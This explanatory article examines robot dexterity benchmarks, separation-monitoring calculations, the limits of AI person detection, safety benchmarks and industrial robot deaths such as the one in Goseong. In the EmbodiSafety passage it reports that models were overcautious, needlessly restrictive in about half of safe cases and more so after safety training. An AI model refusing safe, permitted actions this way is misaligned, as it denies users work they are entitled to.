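The robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, according to Levi. Nobody was steering it, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that it could recover from some of its mistakes. The homes and objects were new to the robot, but Figure had trained it on the same three chores elsewhere.

Google DeepMind's results show which kinds of handling remain difficult. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (July 2026) announced that Gemini Robotics 2 could tie knots and seal ziplock bags with a five-fingered hand, but described human-level dexterity as a goal still ahead. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the hand succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but in only 36 per cent of attempts to screw one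 in and 40 per cent of attempts to seal a ziplock bag.

eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* explains the gap between the two bulb tasks. Unscrewing tolerates a sloppy grip, while screwing in requires the hand to keep the bulb aligned as it twists. The pattern is what Brooks would expect, although the scores cannot separate a lack of touch from other weaknesses in control. A two-fingered gripper with the same model did precise insertions 89.6 per cent of the time, so extra fingers had not yet paid off.

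Progress since then has been quick. Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November, with success rates 30 to 100 per cent higher than before, depending on the task; a 100 per cent increase would take a task from 36 to 72 per cent. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), humanoids running the model worked on live production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. After a few weeks of extra training, they succeeded 96 per cent of the time at taking loose metal brackets from bins and setting them out on trays in the order needed for each car.

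That pilot makes Brooks's ten-year forecast look too pessimistic about minimal dexterity, though a pilot does not show that the work is profitable. The pilot also involved rigid parts in a known place. UA.News reports that Parada, who leads robotics at DeepMind, described a choice between doing a few jobs very accurately and being able to do many.

The Californian company Physical Intelligence is trying to build models that work in a broad range of situations. In April 2026 its π0.7 model folded T-shirts with a pair of industrial arms for which the company had collected no folding data. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that experienced human operators did about as well when they first controlled those arms remotely.

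The robot did less well at cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that it succeeded 5 per cent of the time when it worked alone and 95 per cent when a person talked it through each step. The robot could evidently make the movements but not work out the sequence by itself. The task was also not entirely new, because the training data included a robot arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside.

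In October, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) still listed an inside-out garment among the problems its partners had met. Brooks had described a very similar problem, a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out, as one any eight-year-old can handle.

Comparable success rates are hard to find for Tesla's Optimus and for NEO, 1X's home humanoid. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that NEO will ship with basic autonomy and that owners can book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated jobs. Video of a NEO doing housework may therefore be weak evidence of what it can do alone.

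Shared benchmarks allow a fairer comparison. RoboCasa365 tests models on 50 tasks in simulated kitchens. In October 2026, *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026) reported a success rate of 80.8 per cent on simple tasks that the model had practised, but 30.6 per cent on longer tasks that combined skills in new ways. Its overall score was 58.1 per cent. A few months earlier, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) had reported an overall score of 57.4 per cent, 10.8 points above the previous best, for a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings. Scale again brought a clear gain, but the model still failed in more than four out of ten attempts.

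The averages combine tasks with very different success rates. Over 50 attempts per task, the model in *ZimaBlue* (2026) succeeded 96 per cent of the time at closing a fridge, 16 per cent at searing meat and 6 per cent at packing identical lunches.

### Failures per thousand handlings

Laundry suits today's robots for reasons that don't apply to handling people. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who estimates from videos that robots that learn their tasks are accurate to within 1 to 3 centimetres. That is accurate enough to fold a towel, which takes little force and only requires the hand to open and close, and a camera can check the grip. With the stiff controller from the bedroom example, a 3-centimetre error against someone's ribs would produce a push of 150 newtons.

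The consequences of failure differ even more. A robot that drops a towel can pick it up and try again, and a household that gets most of its towels folded may be quite satisfied. A person whom the robot drops may break a hip. Success rates sound less reassuring when turned into failures:

failures per 1,000 = 1,000 × (1 − success rate)

The table applies this to results with robots and to one large simulated test, in which the model in *TurboVLA* (2026) completed 1,952 of 2,000 attempts. Among the robot results, a two-armed robot in *RxBrain* (2026) set a table in 97 of 100 trials. Dashes mark missing figures.

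| System and task | Trials | Success | New to the robot? | Human help? | Failures per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix 2.5, three household chores | 420 | 56% | Homes and objects | No | 436 |
| Gemini Robotics 2, screwing in a bulb | — | 36% | — | No | 640 |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5, setting out car parts | — | 96% | No | No | 40 |
| π0.7, folding T-shirts | — | 80% | Folding with these arms | No | 200 |
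| π0.7, using an air fryer | — | 95% | Largely | Step-by-step instructions | 50 |
| *RxBrain*, setting a table | 100 | 97% | No | No | 30 |
| *TurboVLA*, simulated tasks | 2,000 | 97.6% | No | No | 24 |

Suppose a care robot handled a resident ten times a day, for example to help her out of bed, wash her and dress her. If it were 96 per cent reliable, like the robots at Mercedes-Benz, it would fail about once every two and a half days. At 99.9 per cent reliability it would fail once in 100 days, which in a home with 50 residents still means a failure every other day. DeepMind's developers consider even 99.9 per cent across all situations extremely difficult, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Роботы осваивают человеческую моторику*.

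Most of those failures need not injure anyone. For example, a robot that fails to get a sleeve over a hand could stop and call a nurse. The number of injuries depends on how often the robot fails and what share of those failures do harm, and a good design would reduce both. Human carers also make mistakes, so the fair comparison is with their record.

A success rate can also leave out injuries. A robot that lifts a woman into her chair has completed the task even if its grip bruises her arms. Pei argues similarly that when a robot handles objects, completing the task does not show that it used the right forces or is ready for use. Tests of physical handling would have to record force, pressure and slipping as well as the outcome.

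They would also need many more trials. If a robot's failure rate is q, its chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. At one failure per thousand, that chance falls to 5 per cent after about 3,000 trials, so it takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to rule out a higher rate with 95 per cent confidence. At the same confidence level, a perfect score in 100 trials would still be compatible with nearly 30 failures per thousand.

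The usual method of reaching such rates is hard to use when the robot handles a person. Physical Intelligence describes a cycle in which developers record examples of a task, train on them, and use the robot's mistakes in testing to decide what to record next. They can repeat this with towels as often as they like. Zhang and colleagues report that recordings of failures and near misses during contact are already scarce, and that this is one reason safety lags behind in general-purpose robot models. To train robots to handle frail people, developers would have to produce most of those failures with mannequins or in simulation, which still reproduces touch poorly.

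## Stopping before contact: detecting people in time

Developers can avoid most of the difficulties of handling a person by keeping the robot from touching anyone. Speed and separation monitoring takes this approach, but it requires more floor space.

### The protective distance

Engineers calculate the smallest safe gap between a person and a robot by adding six distances:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

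*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026), a study of an arm working next to a person, defines the terms:

- S_h is how far the person walks towards the robot before it has stopped. It equals v_h × (T_r + T_s), the person's speed multiplied by the sum of the reaction time and the braking time.
- S_r is how far the robot moves during the reaction time, before it starts to brake. It equals v_r × T_r.
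- S_s is how far the robot moves while braking. If it slows at a steady rate, this is half of v_r × T_s.
- C is the intrusion distance, which allows for a hand or foot getting past the edge of the monitored area before the sensor responds.
- Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm that is approaching them at 1 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm then brakes in 0.3 seconds. The person covers 0.64 metres before the arm stops. The arm covers 0.1 metres during the reaction and 0.15 metres while braking. Adding 0.3 metres for the three allowances brings the total to 1.19 metres.

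If the robot needs 2 seconds to reach a safe stop, as a humanoid that kneels when people approach might, the distance grows to about 4.8 metres, and few bedrooms have that much clear floor. The person's walking accounts for 3.36 metres of it. A better sensor would hardly help, because even an instant reaction would save only 26 centimetres.

The formula first appeared for robots in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot installations, moved the distance calculation into a binding annex. The walking speed comes from ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards. Ding and colleagues cite its fixed values as 1.6 metres per second for a walking body and 2 metres per second for a reaching hand. At the higher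 speed, the 1.2 metres in the example becomes 1.35 metres.

The required distance depends on how fast designers assume people will approach. The study of the shared workspace assumed only 0.8 metres per second, because the space was small. With a slow arm and a total stopping time of 0.23 seconds, that gives a distance of about 35 centimetres. At the standard walking speed, the same arm would need 53 centimetres.

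A running child can be faster than either of the standard speeds. ISO 10218-2 does not cover children, because ISO (2025) restricts the series to workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults. Homes have no such restriction, so designers of home robots would have to choose and justify their own assumed speed.

### Sensors that earn a performance level

The calculation holds only if the sensor reliably triggers the stop. A light curtain stops the machine whenever a beam fails to reach its receiver, so a dead emitter or a cut cable stops the machine just as a person in the way would. Manufacturers add duplicate circuits that check each other, and the best curtains are suitable for performance level e.

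The detection task is also easy to define and test. An engineer can pass a rod of known thickness through the curtain and check that it breaks a beam every time. The thickness of the thinnest reliably detected rod, d, then sets the intrusion allowance in millimetres:

C = 8 × (d − 14)

A light curtain that detects a 30-millimetre rod needs an extra 128 millimetres of distance, because fingers can pass between the beams before the hand blocks one. The required distance does not depend on the person's posture or clothing.

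The usual calculation of how far a light curtain must be from a dangerous machine assumes that the machine stays in place. Ding and colleagues had to allow for a humanoid walking towards the curtain while a person approached from the other side. They restricted the robot's route and speed to limit how fast the two could approach each other. The robot's stopping time also varied with its balance software and with where it was in its stride when the stop command arrived. They used the longest stopping time they had measured and did not present the resulting distance as certified.

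Laser scanners can watch an area instead of a line. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common arrangement with an inner protective field and an outer warning field. Between the two boundaries, the robot's speed falls in proportion to the person's distance:

v = v_nom × (d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀)

Here v_nom is the normal speed, d the distance to the nearest person, d₀ the edge of the protective field and d₁ the edge of the warning field. With boundaries at 1.2 and 2.4 metres, the robot runs at half speed when a person is 1.8 metres away and stops when a person is at 1.2 metres. The same study uses a camera to record where people stand during a shift and then proposes better boundaries. The scanner still triggers the stop, so the robot stops even if the camera misses someone, though the layout may be less efficient.

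ISO 13849 requires a safety function at performance level d to average fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years). Level e requires fewer than one per ten million hours. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-2 required level d unless a risk assessment justified an exception. The 2025 edition sets a minimum level for each safety function in a binding table.

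### Why learned detection struggles to qualify

Telling a person from a trolley, or following a reaching arm, requires a camera and usually a trained network. The network's error rate is far higher than the failure rate that a performance level permits.

Suppose ten people an hour approach a robot, and its camera system misses one approach in 1,000. The system would then fail about once every 100 hours, which is 10,000 times the limit for level d. To meet the limit, it could miss no more than one approach in ten million. Developers would need about 30 million approaches without a miss to show this with 95 per cent confidence. One robot would take more than 300 years to record that many. With 1,000 robots it would take about four months, but retraining the network would weaken the evidence.

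The comparison is rough because a performance level does not cover misses by a camera that is working properly, but a person the camera misses is equally exposed whether or not it has failed.

A camera takes many pictures during one approach, but its errors are not independent, because occlusion, unusual postures and poor light can affect every picture. A woman sitting on the floor beside her bed, half under a quilt in a dark room, looks almost the same in each one, so if the network misses her once, it will probably keep missing her. With one miss per 100 pictures, the chance of missing the same person five times in a row would be one in ten billion if the errors were independent, but in a case like this it is much higher. A second camera beside the first adds little if it runs the same network, though a depth sensor or a camera on the opposite wall may detect the woman.

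A system can also detect a person but classify them as something else. Early reports gave this as the cause of a death at a packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, in 2023.

In tests of complete robots, those that relied only on a learned model to detect people often touched them. *Tripwire* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) added a simulated person to 168 kitchen scenes from RoboCasa365. The person walked through the robot's route, moved objects it was about to grasp, or worked beside it. Any contact counted as a failure. The strongest robot model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, completed 61.9 per cent of the tasks when alone. With the person present, it completed 20.8 per cent without contact and touched the person in about half of all attempts.

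Chen and colleagues then put a larger AI model, the agent, in charge of the robot model. In the ordinary version, the agent gave an instruction and could not intervene until the robot had carried it out. In the improved version, the agent wrote a short program that monitored the scene using a small vision model and a depth camera, and could, for example, stop the robot if a person came close. In scenes that were solvable without the person, the share of contact-free attempts rose from 61.3 to 81.3 per cent. The whole gain disappeared when the agent could not revise the program as the situation changed.

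That is a large improvement without retraining the robot model, but contact still occurred in nearly one attempt in five. The simulation also paused while the models were computing, whereas movement in a real kitchen would continue. On a real robot, a monitoring check took 0.24 seconds on average and a decision by the agent took 4.3 seconds. The table uses these times in the protective-distance formula, with the same speeds and allowances as the first example.

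| Case | Reaction (s) | Braking (s) | Person's approach (m) | Robot's travel (m) | Allowances (m) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast sensor and arm | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Slow stop | 0.1 | 2.0 | 3.36 | 1.10 | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Monitoring check | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Agent decision | 4.3 | 0.3 | 7.36 | 4.45 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

The 0.24 seconds is an average, but a safety calculation must use the longest time that can occur. In one simulated episode, the program stopped the robot when the person came within 0.3 metres. A person walking at a normal pace crosses that gap in 0.19 seconds, before a typical check has finished.

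A fixed rule of this kind doesn't need the AI model. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) points out that a simple conventional program can enforce a rule to halt when someone is within half a metre. A language model given the same rule may refuse safe actions or leave too small a margin. A sensible design would keep the distance limit in the simple program and use the model for matters that need judgement.

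### Nvidia's attempt at certification

In June 2026 the chip maker Nvidia announced Halos for Robotics, which aims to make AI-based detection part of a certified safety system. According to NVIDIA (2026), it combines an operating system, sensor connections, an inspection laboratory and a computer with built-in safety hardware. The first customer is Agility, whose two-legged robot Digit moves goods in warehouses and factories.

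One part of the system uses cameras mounted around the building as well as those on the robot. eWeek's *Nvidia’s New ‘Halos’ System Aims to Make Robots Safer Around Humans* explains that these can cover blind corners and the inside of shipping trailers, so that the robot slows down before it meets anyone. This is a good way to handle occlusion, because a ceiling camera may see a worker whom a shelf hides from the robot. 中村 (2026) reports in *フィジカルAIの次の焦点は「安全」へ* that the system also returns the robot to a safe state when a change in lighting or a blocked camera makes detection less reliable. Agility plans to use Nvidia's technology to detect people more safely.

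Certification was less advanced than the announcement might suggest. Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026) reported that the testing company TÜV Rheinland was inspecting the computer, operating system and sensor connection for "certification readiness". The core of the operating system was already certified, but to ISO 26262, the standard for cars. Quartz (2026) reported that Nvidia and Agility would first check Digit against ISO 13849 and other standards in Nvidia's own laboratory, then seek final certification from an outside body.

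A certificate for the computer and operating system would help by showing that the detection software runs correctly and that the system catches hardware faults, but it would not show how often the network misses a crouching worker. That needs separate evidence about the network, gathered in conditions like those where the robot will work. The fallback for bad lighting works only if the system detects that its view is poor, so it does not help when the view is clear and the network is wrong with high confidence, which can also happen.

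Samuel Reeves, whose company Fort Robotics makes safety controllers, said in a Wall Street Journal report republished by Mint that robots still need to detect a person's presence, location and pose reliably enough for safety decisions to be based on that information.

### Recognising that a situation is dangerous

A robot can keep its distance from everyone and still put a cup of hot coffee where a toddler can reach it. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether AI models recognise such dangers. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues) introduced the first version in March 2025. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a technical report released at the same time, reported that Google's models showed a strong understanding of scenarios based on real injury reports.

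Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) published a harder second version that September in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* This version has three parts. The first has 319 written scenarios based on records from about 100 American hospitals, such as a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to name the most likely injury, judge how severe it would be and predict the effect of a proposed action. The second has 287 short generated videos, 94 of which lead to a realistic injury. The third has 164 images with a rule about what the robot can safely handle. Five people rated each written scenario and each video to establish the correct answers.

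The three leading models of the time named the likely injury in 92.3 per cent of the written scenarios on average. They did worse at judging actions, where even the best scored 74 per cent. On video, accuracy at recognising risks fell by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and by 40 for GPT-5. Video is harder because the model has to spot details, such as a pill in a child's mouth, that a written scenario states outright.

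Jindal and colleagues also asked for the last moment when someone could still have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human raters' answer in 56 per cent of the videos, and its average error was about 0.75 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in that time, which is the entire protective distance in the first example.

Those models are now more than a year old. In July, Hansen and Xu (2026) reported in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google's newer robotics model stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work only once the area was clear. The model scored higher than other models on tests of detecting nearby people and following safety instructions. On a test of finding the exact moment of an event in a video, it was right 91.3 per cent of the time, but its average timing error was 0.96 seconds. Parada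 announced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is unsure.

Google does not offer any of this as a safety function. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a page about an earlier model in the series, states that stopping for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card for the new model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells customers not to use it for safety-critical work, such as healthcare.

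The best general models of late 2026 rarely overlook a hazard altogether but often choose the wrong response. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, gave sixteen models 1,632 decisions based on generated scenes. The possible responses ranged from carrying on, through adding a precaution, to handing over to a person. To score, a model had to choose the right kind of response, identify the risk and propose a workable action:

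complete score = right response × risk identified × workable action

Each of the last two factors is a percentage of the answers that passed the previous step. On single images, Claude Opus 5.5, the leading model, scored 72.6, 95.9 and 80.6 per cent, which multiply to 56.1 per cent, and on sequences of images it scored 61.5 per cent. The scoring was lenient in one respect, because an answer needed to list only half of the necessary precautions to pass.

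On single images, the same model went straight ahead in only 4.6 per cent of the cases that called for caution, but it was needlessly restrictive in 49.2 per cent of those where it was safe to proceed. Safety training can make this overcaution worse. Cui and colleagues trained two small models that never went straight ahead in the sequences that called for caution, but both held back in 71.9 per cent of the safe ones. Staff in a care home might soon switch off a robot that held back so often.

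*GuardianBench* (2026) tests understanding separately from visual perception in another way. It keeps the image the same and changes the instruction from a harmless request to a dangerous one. A model that merely associates knives or stoves with danger will misjudge one of the two requests.

Models can also fail at the earlier step of interpreting the image. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, in seven categories from reading text to tracking moving objects, and found consistent weaknesses. The benchmark tests only this prerequisite, so a good score would not show that a complete robot was reliable.

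People are not always better than models, however. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 85.6 per cent of questions about which objects in real scenes lay within a given distance, compared with 71.3 per cent for people. The people and the models answered different sets of questions, so the comparison is only indicative, and people did better than the standard models in simulated scenes. Separation monitoring depends on judging distance, but one wrong answer in seven falls far short of the reliability that a performance level requires, and a laser scanner measures distance directly.

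### When the robot has to touch someone

Separation monitoring cannot be used for helping someone out of bed. Even if the arm in the first example moved so slowly that it stopped the instant its controller responded, the person could walk 16 centimetres during the 0.1-second reaction, and the allowances would add another 30. The robot must therefore stand still whenever she is within 46 centimetres. Supporting her back requires contact, so the robot has to switch to power and force limiting.

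Detecting a fall does not solve the problem either. A freely falling body drops 90 centimetres in about 0.43 seconds, and a person whose knees buckle takes somewhat longer. An agent that needs 4.3 seconds to decide would finish after the person was already on the floor. Even if a faster system raised the alarm at once, a nurse in the corridor would arrive too late to catch the person.

To catch her, the robot has to account for what its hands can do. Models often failed at this in tests by Jindal and colleagues, whose third set of questions asked them to point only to objects that the robot could handle within its stated limits. Depending on the model, between 38.6 and 75 per cent of answers broke these limits, most often when they concerned the shape or type of the gripper. Further training on just 200 examples brought one model's rate below that of every other model tested, so this weakness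 may be quick to reduce. Cui and colleagues found a related problem in GPT-6 Astra. When it chose the right response and identified the risk correctly in image sequences that called for a precaution, 27.1 per cent of its answers still failed because the proposed handling was inadequate.

Both tests used pictures and answers given in writing or by pointing, so neither tested whether a robot can hold a person without letting them slip or pressing too hard. Once the robot's arms are around the woman, they also block part of its cameras' view, and her nightdress hides much of the rest. The robot then has to rely mainly on touch for facts such as how hard its forearm is pressing on her ribs and whether she has started to slide.

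## A death in a packing plant and the injury record

On the evening of 7 November 2023, a robot killed a technician in his forties at a plant in Goseong, a county in southern South Korea. The plant packed bell peppers and other vegetables for export, and the robot was one of two that lifted boxes onto pallets. The technician worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to check that this one worked properly. According to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), the robot grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries.

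### Two police accounts

The police gave two explanations within about a day. Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* reports the first, that the man was checking the robot's sensor at about 7:45 pm and that police believed the sensor had misidentified him as a box. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* carries a similar version from the news agencies AFP and Yonhap, in which the robot appeared to have malfunctioned.

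That Thursday, a police official who spoke anonymously said the death was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". The robot used sensors to detect boxes, and security video indicated that the man had walked up to it holding a box, which probably set it off. Kang Jin-gi, who headed investigations at the local police station, said the machine had no advanced artificial intelligence and simply moved boxes onto pallets.

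The second account has better support because it draws on the video, though the official said only that the box was the likely trigger. Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* adds that early evidence pointed more to human error than to a fault in the machine. Police were still investigating both possibilities, and no published report or court ruling seems to have settled the question since. AI Incident Database's *インシデント 599*, an entry in a public register of harm involving AI, still gives the first account, in which the reported cause is a failure to distinguish the man from the boxes.

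### Misclassifying a person and having no category for one

A system misclassifies a person when it has a category for people but puts someone in a different one. Engineers can measure the error rate by showing the system many people and counting the mistakes, and they can usually lower it with more training examples or better cameras.

If the second police account is right, the Goseong robot had no such category. Its rule would have been roughly this:

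if a box is present, pick it up; otherwise, wait

When a man holding a box stands in front of the sensor, "a box is present" is a correct reading. The sensor has no error rate for people because nobody designed it to detect them. A more accurate sensor would not have helped him, because it would only have detected the box more reliably. A high performance level would not have helped either, because the robot could move without any failure in the sensor.

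A safety-rated laser scanner does not distinguish people from other objects either, but it can still protect a person because it stops the robot for any object in its protective field. Boxes also have to get in and out, so engineers sometimes suspend a safeguard briefly while a load passes. A person who walks in with the load may then go undetected.

The technician's task made him harder to protect. Testing whether a sensor triggers a robot requires leaving the power on and putting a box in front of the sensor, which may be why he was carrying one. Industrial robots usually have a manual mode for such work, in which the arm moves slowly and only while the technician holds down an enabling switch. It is unclear from the press accounts which mode the robot was in or whether it had a fence. Without those facts, "human error" explains little, because a designer could easily foresee someone making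 the mistake of carrying a box up to a robot that handles boxes.

### How typical the death was

Several researchers have counted robot accidents, using different records. For *Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched the national census of fatal work injuries. For *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (2021), Lee, Shin and Lim collected Korean accident statistics and investigation reports. For *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (2026), Suresh, Konda and colleagues read 2,399 possibly robot-related claims to Ohio's state insurer and confirmed 1,076. They also summarise a study by Sanders and colleagues of the severe-injury reports that US employers send to OSHA. Asia Business Daily gives Korean accident totals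 that include deaths.

| Record | Place and period | Cases | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | US, 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 83% involved stationary robots; in 78% a robot struck the person under its own power |
| Sanders and colleagues | US, 2015–2022 | 77 incidents with severe injuries | Gaps in guards and collision avoidance |
| Lee and colleagues | South Korea, 2009–2019 | 369 accidents | 46% during operation, 43% during maintenance, 11% during installation or preparation |
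| Asia Business Daily | South Korea, 2011–2020 | 355 casualties, including 29 deaths | 53% caught or pinched, 34% collisions |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio, 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | 85% needed only medical care or up to seven days off work |

The Goseong death fits the pattern in most respects. A stationary robot moved under its own power and crushed someone who was there to inspect it. Layne found that many of the American deaths in which a robot struck someone also happened during maintenance. Most of the Korean accidents "during operation" also happened outside routine production work. Lee and colleagues describe people removing debris without stopping the robot properly, checking products, or dealing with an emergency when the robot suddenly moved. Hands and fingers were the most common site of injury, at 31 per cent, but the head and face accounted for 24 per cent and the neck, shoulders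 and chest for 22 per cent.

The Ohio claims give a milder picture because they include minor injuries. About a fifth came from overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting a robot part. Suresh and colleagues classed 75.7 per cent of the claims as involving robotic arms for collaborative applications, but many of these probably involved conventional robots rather than arms designed to work without fences. The claims go back to 2001, when such arms were hardly on the market, and the category covered uses such as welding, assembly and material handling. The reviewers also worked from descriptions of only one to three sentences.

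The word "robot" is also imprecise. News agency reports on Goseong mentioned a robot that had killed a worker at a milk factory in Pyeongtaek in 2022. Asia Business Daily's *Maeil Dairies Cleared of Serious Accident Charges* calls the same machine an automatic pallet supply machine. Prosecutors cleared the company's chief executive and three safety managers because the worker had reached the machine through a narrow inlet for pallets. They considered this route abnormal and the accident therefore unforeseeable.

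### Going inside the fence

People have died after entering robots' working areas since the machines were new. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) describes the death of Robert Williams at a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979. Williams had climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand because the inventory system was malfunctioning, and a transfer vehicle that was still running crushed him from behind. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a Japanese maintenance worker, climbed over a fence that would have cut the robot's power if opened. In 1984 an American die-cast operator crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal, and the rear of the robot pinned him against a safety pole, according to NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*. Hackaday suggests that he thought the back of the robot was safe.

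In many later cases, the robot was stationary when people went in, but restarted while they were inside. US Department of Labor (2023) describes a 20-year-old machine operator who entered a robot cell with three co-workers to clear a sensor fault at an Alabama car-parts factory in 2016. A robot restarted abruptly and crushed her. OSHA cited the company for 51 violations, and a judge upheld most of them.

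A death of this kind occurred in Goseong in September 2026, at a factory owned by an affiliate of the food company Ottogi. A palletising robot developed a fault during a test, and two men went in to check it. According to the company's account in NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026), one came out, assumed the other had too, and pressed the reset button. 설 (2026) reports in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* that the second man was still inside, tidying products on the pallet. The robot crushed his upper body, and he died four days later.

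The standard protection against this mistake is lockout and tagout. Before going in, each person puts a personal padlock and a name tag on the switch that isolates the power, and removes them only after coming out. Pressing reset would then have had no effect, because the second man's lock would still have been in place. The regional broadcaster KNN reported that labour ministry investigators found nobody had followed this procedure. The dead man usually drove a forklift.

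Lockout has the advantage of requiring no machine perception, but it can't protect someone who needs to watch the robot move. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, based on an OSHA record, describes a 2018 case that closely resembles the first Goseong death. A 63-year-old man adjusted a sensor, asked the operator to restart the robots, and watched them complete two cycles. He stepped in during the third, and an arm drove his head onto a metal fixture. In June 2025 a Japanese agency worker leaned between a transfer robot and a welding jig to check the equipment while operating the line, and the robot trapped him. Shizuoka Labour Bureau's *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)* (2026) records that he died the following January.

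Someone can also bypass a safeguard without switching it off for everyone. Ronald Adams, a mechanic, died at a Stellantis engine plant in Michigan in April 2025 after a robot arm pinned him to a conveyor. Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, drawing on the Detroit News's coverage of his widow's lawsuit, reports an allegation that someone had used a special key to electronically bypass the safety interlock, which should have kept people away from the equipment unless it was in a safe mode. The machine's supplier blames Stellantis's working procedures, and the family's lawyer says there is no evidence that Adams used the key himself.

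Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 Korean accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, such as entering a dangerous area. Most of the cases above fit that description, but training is not necessarily the best remedy, because the same accidents could equally be classed as failures to prevent a restart while someone was inside the area. Lee and colleagues also conclude that employers' risk assessments concentrate on mechanical hazards and neglect how operators are likely to behave.

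Most of the machines in these accidents were not designed to recognise people, so very few of the accidents tested that ability. Perception played a clearer part in a 2015 death at an American bottled-water plant, where the raised forks of a driverless forklift came down on a worker. eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) notes that strips of torn pallet wrapping often blocked the vehicles' sensors.

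### Humanoids in public

The known accidents with humanoids have been much less serious. In mid-2026 Mint mentioned one humanoid that danced out of control in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China. Their makers said they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. In 2025 Figure's former head of product safety alleged in a lawsuit that its robots could fracture a person's skull, but this is a claim about possible harm rather than a reported injury.

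The makers' statement is encouraging only to the extent that people have spent time near the robots. Agility's humanoids at one car-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage, so their hours there are almost no evidence of safety at close quarters. A clean record sets only an upper limit on the injury rate. If people spent a million hours within reach of humanoids without a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as three per million hours, at 95 per cent confidence. For someone who works beside a humanoid for 2,000 hours a year, that is a yearly risk of about one in 170. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the hours people have spent near humanoids. Some of the robots now weigh nearly 90 kilograms, so experience with smaller ones may not carry over.

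### Injuries without exposure

The older records also omit the hours workers spent near robots. Ohio's annual claims fell by 51 per cent over twenty years. If workers spent twice as many hours near robots at the end as at the beginning, the risk per hour fell by about three quarters, but if they spent half as many, it hardly changed. Countries are hard to compare for the same reason. South Korea had 29 robot deaths in ten years and the United States 41 in twenty-six, but in 2021 South Korea also had the highest density of industrial robots in the world, at 1,000 per 10,000 employees.

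Fences keep most workers away from robots, so the people injured tend to be those whose jobs take them inside the fence. The large share of maintenance accidents therefore does not show that robots would be harmless to other workers without fences.

Near misses rarely reach any public record. Two days before Adams died, a worker at his plant reported that the robot system had moved while in "test mode", but the report became public only through the lawsuit. Injuries to people who are not at work can also go uncounted. The American and Korean studies draw on workplace records, so similar studies would not have counted the child in China or a care-home resident bruised by a robot lifting her.

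## How hard a robot may touch a person: the pain-limit studies

Power and force limiting depends on knowing how hard a robot may hit or press someone. ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification that also contains the protective-distance formula, sets force and pressure limits for each part of the body. The limits are higher for a brief impact from which the body part can recoil (transient contact) than for a sustained push or clamping (quasi-static contact). Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO has since moved the limits into an annex of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2.

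### Where the limits come from

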